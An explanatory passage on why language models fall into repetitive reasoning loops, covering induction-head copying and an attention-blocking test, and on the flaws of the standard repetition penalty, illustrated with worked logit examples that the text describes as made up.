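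After a few checks, copying could become the main reason the model checks again. The earlier checks give induction heads exact matches to copy, so the wording becomes more fixed and the probability of another check rises above 30%. If the model rephrases the check each time, concept induction heads could still copy its meaning, and a test for ten identical tokens would miss the loop.

To test whether the model is copying or making the same decision again, researchers could block its attention to the earlier checks and see whether it still writes another. If it does, copying isn't necessary for the loop. But blocking attention also hides the evidence that the model has already done those checks, so a model that normally uses that evidence to avoid repeating itself might repeat more.

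A model can also be right to return to a step. If a later result contradicts an earlier one, repeating the calculation may reveal the mistake, so suppressing every repeated step would make some reasoning worse.

### Penalties on repeated tokens

Users can discourage loops without looking inside the model by lowering the logits of tokens that have already appeared. The standard repetition penalty, which Keskar and colleagues introduced in 2019, has a strength θ greater than 1. In its usual implementation, a used token's logit z becomes

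z′ = z/θ if z is positive, and z′ = θz if z is negative.

The penalty does not change the logits of tokens that have not appeared. Many implementations count prompt tokens as having appeared, which creates a problem for quotation. If a user asks for an exact copy of the ferry sentence, every correct token is in the prompt, so the penalty applies to all of them but not to an unused synonym.

The table shows three made-up cases with θ = 1.2. In each, one candidate has appeared before and the other has not.

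| Next token needed | Used token | Unused token | Used token after the penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pier", in a quotation | "pier", 12.0 | "dock", 10.5 | 10.0 | "dock", a misquotation |
| Full stop after "3", in a numbered list | Full stop, 15.0 | Closing bracket, 13.0 | 12.5 | Closing bracket, a broken format |
| A new city, in the same list | "Beijing", 14.0 | "Guangzhou", 12.0 | 11.7 | "Guangzhou", as intended |

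The penalty prevents the repeated city but damages the list's format and the quotation. No single value of θ can fix this, because the right treatment depends on the token's role in the text. The copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small is more selective, since it mainly lowers the logits of tokens that the model already predicts and does not suppress many function words.

The formula also has a mathematical flaw. Adding 6 to every logit changes the probabilities only when the penalty is applied. Before the penalty, "pier" has 82% of the two words' combined probability. The penalty reduces this to 38% if the logits are 12.0 and 10.5, but to 18% if they are 18.0 and 16.5, even though both pairs represent the same prediction.

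A penalty strong enough to spoil a quotation may still fail to stop a loop. If self-reinforcement has raised the looping token's logit to 20 and the best unused token is at 12, dividing by a θ of 1.2 lowers the looping token only to 16.7, so it still ranks first. Changing the choice would take a θ above 1.67, which would do far more damage to ordinary text. The penalty therefore works best before a loop is established, when it is still hard to tell whether the repetition is a mistake or the start of a chorus.
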